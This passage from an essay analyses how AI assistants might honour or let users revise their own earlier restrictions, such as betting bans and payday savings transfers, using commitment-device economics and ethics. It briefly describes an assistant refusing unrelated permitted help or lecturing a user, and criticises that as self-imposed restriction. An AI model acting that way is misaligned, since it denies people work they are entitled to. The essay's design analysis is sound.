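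Supporters were more likely than opponents to have experienced detention (36% compared with 25%), so lack of experience doesn't explain their support. However, only about 6% of the people on the mailing list completed the survey, and those with strong views may have been more likely to respond.

A Dutch interview study suggests that a self-binding directive can work without force. For *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives*, van Melle, van der Ham and colleagues (2023) interviewed seven patients who had a directive, 13 professionals and a policy expert. Participants said directives can reduce compulsory care, and one explained that reminding patients of what they had written can persuade them to accept treatment voluntarily. However, the researchers found these patients through their clinicians, and very few Dutch patients write directives.

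Ulysses contracts are usually justified on the grounds that the patient will temporarily lose the capacity to decide, which doesn't apply to Joan. *Is There an Ethical Dilemma in Xenotransplantation?* rejects them for recipients of animal organs, who don't expect to lose capacity. Scholten and colleagues likewise regard overriding a refusal as impermissible if the patient still has capacity. Some writers have also proposed contracts for addiction, and *Against Ulysses contracts for patients with borderline personality disorder* observes that these would usually apply when the person is most likely still legally competent. Such contracts are closer to Joan's situation and more controversial.

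Under a strict reading of the psychiatric model, then, Joan can bet on Wednesday. But the model's standard is high because the treatment may involve a locked ward and unwanted medication. It seems reasonable to require much less before an assistant declines to discuss football odds, especially when Joan asked it to decline.

### Authority without dates

The Dutch rules favor the earlier directive because the patient had capacity, took advice and described the circumstances she had in mind, not merely because it came first. Schrage takes a similar approach to AI agents. He proposes that users write a charter setting out what an agent should do, what it should question and when it must ask permission. The charter has authority because the user wrote it after reflection, as an explicit commitment, at some distance from temptation, and was willing to let later outcomes count for or against it.

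On this view, Joan's rule prevails on Wednesday because of how she made it. By the same reasoning, she can repeal it on another quiet Sunday, and the assistant should accept that even if it thinks she is making a mistake. A rule she wrote in a panic after a heavy loss would carry less weight.

This seems the best of the three answers for the betting rule, since it protects Joan on match nights without letting a decision she made one Sunday bind her for the rest of her life. But it isn't neutral, because requiring distance from temptation excludes the tempted Joan, who might fairly complain that nobody consulted her about the procedure. Schelling noticed the same bias in his own work, since he wrote only when he was awake and the self that would rather stay in bed had no say.

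An assistant may also struggle to tell whether Joan met the conditions. It can see that she wrote the rule at 3 p.m. on a Sunday, but not whether she was calm or whether her sister was standing behind her.

### What the agent does while it waits

In his sample charter for a finance chief, Schrage tells the agent not to treat her latest instruction as automatically superior to her earlier commitments. In his example, a late-night vendor renewal breaks her own rule, and the agent "doesn't comply or refuse" but logs the conflict and returns it to her for a decision.

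Under the charter, the agent also can't simply ask Joan to confirm an important decision. It must ask whether an assumption, a criterion for success, a constraint or a trade-off has changed, and if nothing has, it should say so. On Wednesday, Joan might have to write, "Nothing has changed, I just want to bet," which is harder to admit than answering "yes" to a request for confirmation. The agent also records how her reversals turn out, so that she can learn which kinds improve her decisions.

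Schrage acknowledges that he borrows the vocabulary of game theory without its mathematics, and leaves a formal model for later. Such a model would have to cover what happens while the decision is pending, because the agent is either acting or not acting in the meantime. If it is still waiting when the supplier's offer expires at midnight, or when Joan's match kicks off, it has in effect refused.

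The agent's timing also matters, because choosing when to ask Joan to resolve the conflict comes close to choosing which instruction wins. If it asks immediately, she answers while she is tempted, but if it waits until Sunday, when she is calm, the match is over.

The paper comes closest to an answer with what Schrage calls "Reflective Escrow". The agent finishes the task but withholds the result until the user revises her request in one of the four ways listed in the charter. He would reserve this for consequential conflicts. Joan could have her odds as soon as she supplied a changed assumption, and a football fan can always find one, such as a striker's recovery from injury. Schrage expects people to interpret matters in their own favor, so he would also have a second agent argue against them. He offers no evidence on how well either idea works.

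Under the betting rule, the assistant should probably not help Joan bet while it waits. She would lose some enjoyment by missing a bet she would have been glad of, but she could lose her rent money on one she regrets. It's much less obvious which mistake would be worse with the vendor renewal.

### The assistant's own interests

Helpers have preferences of their own. Schelling, who had quit smoking, admitted that he preferred the people near him not to smoke. An assistant's maker has commercial interests too. Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* that assistants must respond to the competing claims of users, developers and society. Many of them work at Google, which makes such assistants. They warn that an assistant's conversational abilities and personalization leave people vulnerable to inappropriate influence. Schrage thinks that without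 a charter, an agent inherits whatever objective its platform optimizes, which is rarely the user's own.

If a company earns more when people use its assistant more, it benefits from a long chat about odds and may lose Joan to a competitor if the assistant refuses. A company worried about lawsuits might instead want to interpret her rule as broadly as possible. Neither paper measures whether such incentives change how assistants handle a case like hers.

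The assistant may also have helped to write the rule. Scholten and colleagues found that patients and clinicians raised few of the philosophers' objections to Ulysses contracts but did worry about undue influence during drafting. One suggested remedy is to involve a relative or a neutral person. If an assistant proposes Joan's rule, words it, and later decides whether the office pool is an exception, it alone does jobs that Dutch law divides among several people.

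Refusing can be paternalistic even though Joan asked for it, because the assistant overrides what a competent adult now wants in order to protect her. Her earlier request makes refusing easier to defend, but only for the things she asked it to refuse. If the assistant also refuses to explain odds for her probability course, or lectures her about gambling, it is imposing its own restrictions on her.

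It can't solve the problem by trying to have no influence. Kanwal and Tran argue that people form their preferences partly through interaction, so an AI system will inevitably affect what its users come to want. They propose limiting that effect. In simplified form, one of their limits is

Σₜ d(θₜ, θₜ⁰) ≤ B

Here θₜ is Joan's expected preferences at time t if she used the assistant, and θₜ⁰ is the preferences she would have under some baseline, such as minimal intervention. The function d measures how far apart they are, and B is the most total influence allowed. A second limit caps how far the assistant can shift her preferences in a single step. Depending on where designers set the limits, the assistant might remind Joan of her rule on Wednesday but not spend months talking her into or out of gambling.

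Another of their constraints, reflective endorsement, evaluates the whole course of events by the preferences a person has at the end of a chosen period. So neither Joan's preferences on Sunday nor those on Wednesday settle which instruction should win. But the result depends on the period chosen, since Joan may be furious about a lost bet on Thursday and have forgotten it five years later. By then the assistant may also have helped shape her opinion.

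Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that their framework doesn't determine which changes in preferences count as improvements. They also think a baseline of no intervention is inadequate for addiction, because leaving someone alone may leave her addicted.

They also discuss a more cautious test from other researchers, under which a system should act only if the result is at least as good as inaction according to every set of preferences the person might have. This test rules out helping Joan bet on Wednesday, because of her Sunday preferences, and moving her $100 on payday, because of her Friday preferences. It would protect her betting rule but block her savings rule, although she may have thought equally carefully about both.

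### When someone else is counting on it

One problem with the betting rule is that Joan both makes and receives the promise. According to Schelling, the law enforces promises only when they are made to somebody else. The person who receives a promise can release the person who made it, so someone who promises herself to stop smoking can let herself off whenever she wants a cigarette. He calls such a promise a vow, a term he takes from the legal scholar Charles Fried. The Army, by contrast, can hold a recruit to his enlistment because it has its own interest in the agreement.

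If Joan stops sending $50 a month toward her mother's heating, her sister can reasonably complain that she had planned around the money, even if Joan decided calmly. The assistant works for Joan, so it should generally let her cancel. But it has good reason to mention that her sister is expecting the payment and to offer to tell her sister about the change. Joan's 2% for charity is more like a vow if she has told nobody. If she has pledged it to a charity that is now budgeting for it, she owes the charity something, although Schelling notes that the law wouldn't hold her to a promised gift.

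The betting rule could also become a promise to someone else. Suppose Joan's sister lent her $500 on the condition that Joan stop betting until she had repaid it. Joan couldn't then fairly release herself from the rule on Wednesday, even if her Sunday and Wednesday selves agreed. The assistant would have a reason to keep the rule that doesn't depend on which Joan is authentic. But if Joan needed the money too badly to refuse the condition, the assistant would be enforcing her sister's rule as if it were Joan's own.

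## How to design the right to revise

An assistant needs a rule for Joan's Wednesday request before Wednesday. The same rule has to handle lapses, changes of mind and repairs, because all three can be worded the same way. Economists have studied the similar problem of how a person should restrict her own future spending when she expects both temptation and new information.

### Spending that a calm person would never want

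In *Commitment vs. Flexibility*, Amador, Werning and Angeletos (2006) model a person who divides her money between spending now and saving for later. She learns how badly she needs it now only when the time comes to decide. She then maximizes

θU(c) + βW(k)

Here c is the amount she spends, k is the amount she saves, and U and W measure the satisfaction each brings. The number θ (theta) is the strength of her present need, and β is her present bias, as before. If she could decide in advance for each possible need, she would maximize the same expression without β.

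Only she knows θ, so an outsider can't tell whether a large withdrawal reflects a real need or a strong temptation. If an outsider could verify θ, she could sign a contract that released the right amount for each need, and temptation would do no harm.

Amador and colleagues prove that the best restriction always includes a minimum level of saving. A tempted person with a need of θ chooses exactly as a calm person with a need of θ/β would. With a β of 0.7, someone with a need of 1.4 therefore chooses as if her need were 2. If 2 is the worst emergency Joan could face, then whenever her need is above 1.4, she asks for more than she would calmly want in any emergency. A rule that blocks only this excess never denies her anything she would calmly want.

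Suppose Joan has $100 to divide and her satisfaction follows a logarithmic curve. Her need is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 2.

| Joan's need | What she would calmly spend | What she spends if free | What she spends with the best minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average (1) | $50 | $59 | $59 |
| High (1.5) | $60 | $68 | $61 |
| Worst possible (2) | $67 | $74 | $61 |

The best minimum here is to save $39. It comes from the condition

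θₚ/β = the average of θ when θ ≥ θₚ

where θₚ is the need at which the minimum starts to bind, about 1.08 in this case. A minimum of $33 would stop only spending that no emergency could justify. The best one is higher because it also restrains Joan in moderate emergencies, at the price of leaving her short in severe ones. If her β were 0.5, it would rise to $43.

The rule doesn't reduce the $9 she overspends on an average payday. A higher minimum would prevent some of that overspending but cost her more in emergencies than it saved.

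A minimum alone is the best rule if (1 − β)θf(θ) + F(θ) never falls as θ rises toward θₚ, where f(θ) is the probability density of need θ and F(θ) is the probability of a need no greater than θ. Roughly, needs must not become rarer too abruptly as they grow more severe. Many common distributions meet this condition, and nearly all do when temptation is mild. The condition can fail if Joan has many ordinary paydays, a few serious emergencies and almost nothing in between. A better rule might then forbid certain intermediate amounts, or make her waste some money to get them.

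Joan needs only an account she can't draw on for a set time to enforce a minimum level of saving. She could lock $39 of every $100 and do as she liked with the rest, and the assistant would never have to assess her reasons. Amador and colleagues reach similar results when resisting temptation is itself unpleasant, as in Gul and Pesendorfer's model.

Sometimes a contract can provide both commitment and flexibility. Bond and Sigurdsson (2018), whose paper is also called *Commitment Contracts*, find that the key condition is that when people strongly want to spend today, extra money is worth little to them later. A car repair might meet this condition, since Joan will have a working car next month, but losing her job would not.

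### What a fee can correct

A fee is more flexible than a fixed minimum, because Joan can still get the money if she is willing to pay. *Optimal Illiquidity* (Beshears, Choi and colleagues, 2025) compares the two approaches in a hypothetical case where a government designs retirement accounts for people who don't foresee their own present bias.

If everyone has the same β, a single account with an early-withdrawal penalty of about 1 − β comes close to the best possible result. With a β of 0.7, the penalty is 30%. A saver who withdraws a dollar gets 70 cents now and gives up a dollar later, which feels to her like 70 cents. The penalty cancels the bias, so she withdraws only when she has a good reason to. In a simulation with a β of 0.6, this account was worth the same as a 2.8% increase in everyone's wealth. A pair of accounts, one open and one locked until retirement, was worth 2.5%.

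The ranking changes if people's present bias differs and the government can't observe it. A saver with a need of 1.4 and a β of 0.7 withdraws the same amount as one with a need of 1 and a β of 0.5 (a lower β means stronger present bias), so no single penalty suits both. An open account paired with a locked one then does nearly as well as any system could, because the locked account helps people with a low β a great deal and does the others little harm. Beshears and colleagues find that adding a third account with a penalty of about 13% brings a small further gain, but people with a low β pay most of the penalties.

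Their case for fees also depends on where the money goes. In their model, the government returns the penalties to the population. The earlier model allows no such transfers, so a fee there is a pure loss. Joan's fee would also be a loss to her, whether it went to a charity or to the assistant's maker. If the maker kept the fees, it would earn more each time she lapsed.

The company could instead offer several devices and let customers choose among them. *Commitment, Flexibility, and Optimal Screening of Time Inconsistency* (Galperti, 2015) examines this case. If a seller can observe how inconsistent each customer is, it can give everyone the right amount of flexibility. If it can't, some customers would choose a device meant for somebody else. To prevent that, the seller removes useful flexibility from the device for the more inconsistent customers, which leaves them less room to respond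 to real needs.

### Three rules on payday

Joan's savings rule shows how a fee compares with a notice period. Her β is 0.7 again, and saving the $100 is worth 130 to her later. Spending it is worth 100 on an ordinary payday and 200 in an emergency, but only 120 if she has to wait a day in an emergency, perhaps because her landlord has added a late charge. Let q be the probability of an emergency on any payday.

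The table gives the result of each rule from the long-run perspective, which leaves out β.

| Rule | Ordinary payday | Emergency | Ordinary payday if β is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free revision | Spends, 100 | Spends, 200 | Spends, 100 |
| One-day notice period | Saves, 130 | Saves, 130 | Saves, 130 |
| Fee of 20 | Saves, 130 | Pays and spends, 180 | Pays and spends, 80 |

With a notice period, both options are again in the future, so she picks the larger one, which is saving even in an emergency (130 against 120 for spending). With a fee, ordinary spending is worth 80, less than the 91 that saving feels worth on the day, so she saves. In an emergency, she pays the fee to spend and is still left with 180.

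On average, free revision is worth 100 + 100q, the notice period 130, and the fee 130 + 50q. The notice period is therefore better than free revision if q is below 0.3, and the fee is better than free revision if q is below 0.6. The fee is also better than the notice period as long as emergencies sometimes happen.

That advantage disappears if the designer misjudges β. If β is 0.5, saving feels worth only 65 on payday. Joan pays the fee, spends the money and ends up with 80, which is 20 less than if she could have canceled for free. The notice period still works, because half of 100 is less than half of 130, and the same is true for any other β. A designer can therefore choose a delay without measuring anyone's present bias, but needs a good estimate of it to choose a fee.

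The fee has to exceed 100 − 130β to stop ordinary spending. That threshold is 9 if β is 0.7 and 35 if β is 0.5. A fee of 40 would work for any β above about 0.46, but Joan would lose 40 in every emergency, and the fee would beat free revision only if q were below 0.43. When emergencies are rare, setting the fee too high is still safer than setting it too low. People who choose their own fee often set it too low, like the clients in *When Commitment Fails* who chose the smallest penalty the bank allowed.

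To choose a delay, a designer instead needs to know how long the temptation lasts, because the delay must outlast it, and whether emergencies can wait. In this example, the notice period does no better than an unbreakable lock, because after a day's wait the money is worth too little in an emergency for Joan to ask for it. If it were still worth 190 on Saturday, she would ask for it, and the notice period would beat the fee. A designer who knows that most of Joan's emergencies are bills due next week should prefer the delay.

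Letting Joan choose between cancelling for free with a day's notice and paying 20 to cancel at once would have the same weakness as the fee alone. With a β of 0.5, she would pay the 20 on an ordinary payday.

### Matching the rule to the instruction

Chen and Schmidt (2024), in *Exploring a Behavioral Model of "Positive Friction" in Human-AI Interaction*, classify obstacles that can benefit the people who face them. To curb impulses, they suggest waiting periods, timeouts, limited access, and oversight by other people. They distinguish these from obstacles that interrupt people on autopilot, such as a dialog box before someone quits an application.

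They don't test the classification, but it helps to explain why a reminder works better against forgetting than against present bias.

| Right to revise | What it stops | What it blocks wrongly | What it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free change | Nothing | Nothing | A weekly status report |
| Confirmation with a reminder of the original reason | Changes due to habit or forgetting | Very little, though people stop reading it if it appears too often | The 2% for charity |
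| Notice period | Impulses that fade before it ends | Urgent needs and urgent repairs | The payday transfer |
| One-way rule | The same impulses, while letting her tighten the rule at once | Quick relief from a rule she made too strict in a bad moment | The betting rule |
| Fee | Lapses that feel worth less than the fee | Emergencies she can't afford to pay for | The payday transfer, if her record gives a good estimate of β |
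| Key-holder (someone who must agree before a rule loosens) | Changes she would be embarrassed to explain | Private reasons, and anything urgent while the key-holder is away | The betting rule, if she keeps waiting out the notice period and then betting |
| Expiry with renewal | Rules that have outlived their reason | Useful rules that she forgets to renew | Hints instead of answers, until the exam |

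The betting rule is stricter than the others because Joan can't undo a lost bet, while missing a good one does her little harm. The charity rule is light, even though strangers bear the loss, because it is hard to tell whether cutting the donation or promising so much was the impulsive act. The assistant can at least remind her that the charity expects the money.

The setting that gives hints instead of answers is the most awkward case. A student who has finished a quiz needs the answers to check it, and if the assistant refuses, she can switch to another. A notice period might work better than a refusal, since a student who is still working could use the time to try the problem again. Ten minutes is a guess at the right length, and the wait should not apply to finished work.

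Any rule Joan chooses has to apply to changes to the rule itself. If she can set her notice period to zero with immediate effect, she can avoid it whenever she likes. She can also avoid it by deleting the saved instruction or opening a temporary chat that ignores it, so a designer who wants the notice period to work has to delay those too, at least for the subject the rule covers.

Repairs to a rule should take effect faster than other changes. Joan could tell the assistant on Friday that expenses refunds don't count as paydays, and it could apply the correction from the next deposit onward. The notice period will have passed by then anyway, so only Friday's disputed $100 has to wait. With the betting rule, the assistant could immediately answer any question that doesn't help her place a bet. It could help with her probability homework or explain how to close a betting account, but it couldn't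 give her tonight's odds.

### Asking at setup

Few people will think about a right to revise unless prompted, and the obvious time to prompt them is when they write the instruction. A recent experiment gives some reason to keep that exchange short, rather than have the assistant interview them about the goal, its purpose, the likely temptations and every exception worth allowing.

Schimpf, Christoforakos and colleagues (2026) report the experiment in *Supporting Effective Goal Setting with LLM-Based Chatbots*. In December 2024, they recruited people in the UK and analyzed results from 543 of them. Each participant used one of five chatbots, assigned at random, to set a personal goal and plan an action toward it. Goals included running a marathon and learning Python. The simplest chatbot explained what makes a good goal and a good plan, then collected the answers like a form. The most elaborate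 used OpenAI's GPT-4o to lead participants through each step, offer examples and ask about anything vague.

The elaborate chatbot produced much more specific goals than the simple one (3.62 out of 4, compared with 2.15) and better plans (3.24 out of 4, compared with 0.85). But participants who used it reported less commitment to their goals (3.96 out of 5, compared with 4.22) and a weaker intention to act (5.22, compared with 5.87). The difference in intention was statistically significant. The overall effect on commitment was not, so that finding is only suggestive.

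A chatbot with more personality might not fix this. Participants who used the elaborate chatbot felt more as if they were dealing with another person, and those who felt that way tended to be more committed. But something else about the elaborate version more than offset that benefit.

Schimpf and colleagues suggest that spelling out the details made people more aware of the effort involved, or that the questioning made the goal feel less like their own. If people became more realistic, lower commitment could protect them from pursuing goals that didn't suit them. The gym members who accepted fewer contracts after seeing their attendance records may have benefited in the same way. But if the goal felt less like their own, the interview did some harm.

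The researchers asked their questions right after a 10-to-15-minute chat and didn't check whether anyone reached a goal, so the better plans may have more than made up for the weaker intentions. Joan also needs less enthusiasm for a standing instruction than for a marathon, because the $100 moves on payday whether or not she feels committed, and her enthusiasm matters mainly when she considers canceling.

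Schimpf and colleagues recommend helping people find a goal they care about before making it specific, and leaving them in control of the details. For Joan's savings rule, two questions might be enough. The assistant could ask why she wants to save, and keep her answer for later reminders. It could then ask whether to wait a day before complying if she tells it on a payday to stop.

If she skips the second question, the designer has to choose for her. A one-day notice period seems a reasonable default for savings. A naive user would never ask for one, and anyone who dislikes it can decline it on Sunday, when the $100 isn't yet tempting. The assistant should tell her about the default, or she may first learn of it when her rent is due.

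A betting rule that Joan writes an hour after a heavy loss needs different handling. The assistant could apply it immediately but only for a week, then ask her on a quiet day whether she wants a longer term. This would protect her right away without committing her to five years so soon after the loss.

### Going to another provider

Joan can get around even a well-chosen rule by asking a different assistant. Gambling registers such as GAMSTOP have a similar problem. Gambling.com's *Gambling Commission: Access Friction Pushes Players To Illegal Sites* (2026) describes research by the British regulator into why people use illegal gambling sites. Two important reasons were that they had searched for sites outside GAMSTOP and were wary of checks on their personal data. This suggests that some people respond to a barrier by looking for a way around it. It doesn't show that the register fails,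 because people who joined it and stopped gambling wouldn't be on those sites.

Some gaps are legal. *Coroner Urges National Lottery To Join GAMSTOP* (2026) reports that, after a gambling-related death, a coroner asked the regulator to bring the National Lottery's draw games into the scheme.

Newer evidence also suggests that AI assistants make such gaps easier to find. A Dutch organization that runs a quality mark for websites that refer players to casinos asked ten AI assistants nine questions. Tupikova (2026) reports in *Dutch Study Finds All 10 AI Assistants Named Unlicensed Casinos* that every assistant named at least one casino without a Dutch license and that three listed such casinos as legal. Evans (2026) reports in *New study finds AI assistants wrongly label unlicensed casinos as KSA-approved* that some answers wrongly implied approval by the KSA, the Dutch regulator.

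Shared systems could in principle carry her rule from one assistant to another. Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, propose technical systems outside any individual agent. One, identity binding, would link an agent or its actions to a legal person. It could reveal very little, for example only that a real person is responsible for the agent. A similar system might let a second assistant learn that its user has a betting rule without learning who she is.

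The proposal's commitment devices hold agents to agreements with one another, but they don't hold a user to her own earlier decision. Chan and colleagues also note that identifiers for agents are useful only if other parties recognize them. An assistant that ignored Joan's rule might attract customers who wanted to escape their own rules.

By contrast, they expect rollbacks, which void or undo an agent's action, to be useful even if few companies adopt them. A rollback could sometimes replace a notice period. For example, Joan could buy the jacket on Friday and decide on Sunday whether the agent should return it. But nobody will refund a losing bet, so the betting rule still needs a notice period.

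For now, putting the restriction at a point that every route has to pass through is more practical. Any assistant can recommend a casino to Joan, but a gambling block at her bank can stop the payment whichever assistant she asked. She would still need to block her other cards, and the bank might not recognize every unlicensed site.

### False emergencies

If the assistant releases the $100 whenever Joan mentions rent, she will learn to mention rent. She may not be lying, since most people have some bill they could call urgent. A rule that depends on stated reasons therefore tends to weaken over time, which is why the economic models are designed to find rules that work without verification.

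An assistant can verify more than those models assume. With access to Joan's email and bank account, it could see that her rent went up or that a garage sent her an invoice, and release the money immediately. That would ease the trade-off between commitment and flexibility for emergencies that leave a record. But the assistant would also learn a great deal about her life, and the access wouldn't help with needs that leave no record, such as lending cash to a friend who has to leave home that night.

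Paying the bill directly is often better than judging the request. If the assistant sends the $100 to the landlord, Joan gains little by inventing an emergency, because she can't spend that money on a jacket. The payment could still free up other money for the jacket, but only if she has some. Relying on direct payment too heavily is risky, though, because children in the school savings program in Uganda saved less when they could spend the money only on school expenses.

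Another option is to give Joan two immediate exceptions a year without asking for a reason. They would cover emergencies that she can't or doesn't want to document. But present bias makes her undervalue saving an exception for later, so she may use them on things like a jacket and have none left when her car breaks down in March.

### Key-holders who abuse their control

A key-holder can judge things that software can't. Joan's sister would probably know whether the car had really broken down. But she might refuse out of spite, demand a favor in return, or use the requests to keep track of Joan's life. The danger is far greater with a controlling partner, who could use a rule meant to stop betting to keep Joan from having money of her own.

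Designers can limit that power while keeping most of the benefit. The key-holder could be allowed to delay a change for a few days but not to refuse it forever. She could see the request but not the conversation behind it. The arrangement should never cover money for food, rent or travel, and it should end on a fixed date unless Joan renews it.

Joan also needs a way to remove the key-holder without the key-holder's agreement. If she is in an abusive relationship, a notice like the one parents get when a teenager unlinks her ChatGPT account could be dangerous, so she would need to be able to do it without a notice being sent. That option would also help someone who just wants to bet tonight. A week's delay would make it much less useful for that, but may be too long for a person who has to get away. Where the two conflict, protecting her safety should come before preventing lapses.

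The assistant can't confirm that Joan chose the arrangement freely. It can ask her when she is using her own account alone, and it can refuse to let anyone else set it up for her. Neither step would protect her from someone who had told her what to answer, so an assistant probably shouldn't suggest a key-holder unless weaker rules have already failed.

### Instructions that outlive their reason

Some rules stay in place after they are no longer needed because nobody changes them. Joan may have set a rule to save for a deposit on an apartment that she has since bought, or to avoid betting until she repaid a loan from her sister, which she has now done. Present bias helps keep such rules in place, just as it led Joan to put off fixing her charity rule. A notice period makes this slightly worse by delaying the benefit of a change.

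If Joan gave a reason at setup, the assistant can watch for when that reason no longer applies. It could ask about the savings rule when the balance reaches the deposit she needed, and about the betting rule when the last repayment goes through. This is better than asking at fixed intervals, when nothing may have changed. It also means fewer questions, which matters because most of the long-term HabitLab users who had to keep choosing ended up with no intervention.

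Many rules have no natural end, so they need a review date. The assistant should schedule the review for a time when she is unlikely to be tempted, such as a Sunday for the savings rule and outside the football season for the betting rule. It can also show her what has happened since she last decided, using the kind of record Schrage recommends. If she canceled four transfers last year and was glad each time, she may want a lower amount or no notice period. If she regretted three of the cancellations, she may want to keep the rule and lengthen the wait.

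The remaining choice is what happens if she doesn't answer. The betting rule should continue, because she may have ignored the message because she no longer thinks about betting, and ending the rule automatically could put her back at risk. She could still end it with the usual notice. The rule about hints should end after the exam, since the student can easily set it up again next term. Continuing the payday transfer keeps up a useful habit, but if Joan's income has fallen and she has stopped reading her messages, the assistant may be moving money she now needs for food. It could pause the transfer if her balance falls below a level she chose at setup.
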